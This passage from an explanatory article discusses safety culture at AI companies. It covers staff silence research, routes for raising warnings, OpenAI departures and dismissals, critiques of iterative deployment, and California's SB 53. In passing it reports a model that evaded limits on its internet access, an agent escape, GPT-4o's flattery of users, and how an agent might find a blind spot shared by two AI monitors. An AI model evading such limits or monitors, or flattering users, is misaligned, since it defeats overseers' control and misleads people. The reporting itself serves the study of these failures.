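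The lead can prevent this by printing the original limit beside every result and making each exception expire at the next release. Someone who didn't approve the previous exception should decide on the next one. If the rule is too strict, the company should change it before anyone sees the new results. Phrases such as "known issue" and "same as last time" are a sign that people have stopped comparing results with the rule.

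### Research on whether staff speak up

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals for a 2003 study of silence at work. Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for example as a troublemaker. Some thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample is small and did not include anyone testing AI models, but most engineers would recognise the reasons.

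A 2014 experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues provides stronger evidence that the person in charge affects whether people speak up. The researchers randomly assigned 55 medical students to a simulated operation with a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged questions. The surgeon then told them to do something wrong. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). A student in a simulation has less to lose than an engineer who needs a promotion, but a lead can easily open a launch review by asking what would make the release a mistake.

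Staff also know what can happen to people who take concerns outside the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies. Of the employees named as sources, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. These were accusations of fraud, so people who raise safety doubts internally may fare better.

AI staff have been unusually willing to speak publicly, at least as a group. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ. One signatory, Jasmine Wang, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of the staff at these companies. But signing a letter with many colleagues is easier than telling your own manager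 that a model isn't ready.

### Building more than one route

An engineer whose manager is blocking a concern needs another way to reach someone with authority. The lead can set up several, but each has drawbacks.

| Route | What it costs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Written objection that a manager must answer | A few hours of a manager's time for each | The manager sends everyone the same reply |
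| Second reporting line | Another senior person's time, and some friction with the direct manager | The second manager simply asks the first what to do |
| Anonymous channel | A trained investigator, and time spent on vague or unfair reports | Colleagues guess who wrote the report |
| Access to the board | Directors' time, and some of the executives' trust | Directors pass the warning back to the executive it concerns |

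Engineers should be able to object in writing at any time, not only at a launch review. The manager might have five working days to reply and say what evidence would change her mind. If she misses the deadline, the objection goes to her own manager automatically, so the engineer doesn't have to decide whether to complain about her. A few people will object to everything, and the lead can group their repeated points and answer them once.

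The more specific an anonymous warning is, the easier it can be to work out who sent it. If only three people have seen the asthma results, an unsigned report about them has three possible authors. The system should let the investigator send questions back without learning the sender's name, and managers should be barred from trying to identify the sender. A rise in reports isn't necessarily bad news. Stubben and Welch (2020) found that US companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less in settlements. This is a correlation, and good management may explain both the greater use of reporting systems and the lower legal costs.

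OpenAI's history suggests that access to the board is not the strongest route for staff warnings. Five people told Reuters that staff began warning the company's leaders and directors about weak security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, Reuters report in The Indian Express). Some of them concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023, researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some directors after an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. He says the memo was one reason, but OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

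OpenAI told Reuters it invests heavily in security and now regularly reviews its internal tools. One source said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The directors may have acted without staff seeing it, which would itself be a fault in the process for raising warnings. A director who receives a warning should tell the sender what the board decided, even if it decided to do nothing.

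These routes are all too slow when a model is already doing damage, so the engineer on duty needs the power to pause it.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson was OpenAI's safety transparency lead. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw its launch reports. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that he should have stayed and fought for deeper change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

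Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and described a culture of "perpetual sprints", as Asianet Newsable reports. His examples were the Hugging Face attack and a later model that got around limits on its internet access. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he wanted the companies to copy the slow planning and backup safeguards of nuclear plants and airports, so that one person's mistake would not be enough to cause a disaster.

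An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had done both within the previous month, which partly supports the reply. But the main pauses followed security failures, which fits Robinson's complaint that the company waits for failures.

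There is a good case for releasing models gradually and learning from their use. Some faults are so rare that testers would need millions of conversations to find them, and users do things that no tester thought of. Releasing weaker models first also gives hospitals, schools and governments time to learn how these systems fail while the damage is still limited. If a company kept its models secret for five years and then released the best one, it would have to discover all these problems at once, in a far more powerful system.

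But the argument works only if the harm is small enough to survive, quickly visible, and reversible. GPT-4o's flattery was visible within days, although the company couldn't undo all its effects. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer was involved, so a more gradual release would not have limited it. Both sides could accept a company learning about rude or flattering answers from its users, and still disagree about whether it may train the next agent before it understands why the last one escaped.

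Nuclear plants and airports also differ from AI companies in ways that weaken Robinson's comparison. Their engineers work with designs that stay the same for decades, and they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. US guidance for airliners can therefore set a limit of about once per billion flight hours for any failure that would destroy the aircraft. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model that is only months old.

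Redundancy is also harder to achieve. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, independently, they fail together only once in 10,000. But if one in five of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 500. Each of Challenger's booster joints had two seals, and the cold stiffened both. Two AI monitors built from similar models may likewise share a blind spot, and an agent, unlike a mechanical fault, can search for it.

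These industries also learned much of what they know from accidents, so they don't offer a complete alternative to trial and error. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than a meltdown. If he is right, the lack of known failure rates is a reason for a company to leave a wider safety margin, because it can't calculate how much it needs.

Some safety practices in nuclear power and aviation don't depend on failure rates. Operators can shut down a reactor without asking the people who sell its electricity. Pilots report near misses, and the US nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. The evaluators who have begun working inside AI companies resemble those inspectors, but they have no legal power to order a repair.

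### Resignations and dismissals at OpenAI

Jan Leike had left with the same complaint before Robinson. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that over the previous years safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In reply, Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

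The next day, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. In June, former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements to silence people. OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) reports that several current OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously because they feared reprisals.

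In the latest dispute, OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside group that evaluates AI models. All three had recently posted publicly about AI risks, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Each gives a different reason, KJZZ reports. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says he heard it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Wang says it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for work, and says she couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

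In an open letter to board members and safety committees, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied leaking and said they had talked to outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It also told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once.

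Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal.

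Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing its secrets or private facts about the researchers. They may also have broken a rule in a way that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. Records of how it treated other employees who broke the same rule would help show whether that happened, but only OpenAI has them. Many people use disappearing messages by habit, so using them doesn't prove that anyone leaked, but it leaves an innocent person without the evidence that would clear her.

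Whoever is right about the dismissals, other engineers who can't tell which act led to them will probably avoid anything similar, including useful conversations with evaluators. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

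A company can do that without discussing the case. It can give staff a recorded channel for talking to evaluators, so that both sides can later show what they said. When it dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern within the past year, it should give them the reason in writing and have a director outside their reporting line review the decision.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies can't punish a covered employee for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract to prevent the report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

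Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and bring reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A lead at a company without this legal duty would have to argue for such a channel.

The protection is narrow in several ways:

- **Who it covers:** only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who stumbles on a danger may fall outside it, and so do contractors.
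- **What they can report:** a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- **Whom they can tell:** the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists aren't on the list, and neither are outside evaluators such as METR.

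The last limit matters for anyone in the position of OpenAI's three researchers, who deny sharing confidential information. If an employee passed a warning to an evaluator without permission, this law wouldn't protect that disclosure.

Other California laws protect employees in any industry who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency. These laws may not help someone whose company is doing something dangerous but legal. The red teamer who found the asthma answer has that problem. The health company has never trained a frontier model, and its chatbot would harm patients one at a time. Her protection depends mostly on what the company has promised her in writing, so the lead should get that promise signed before the red team starts work.
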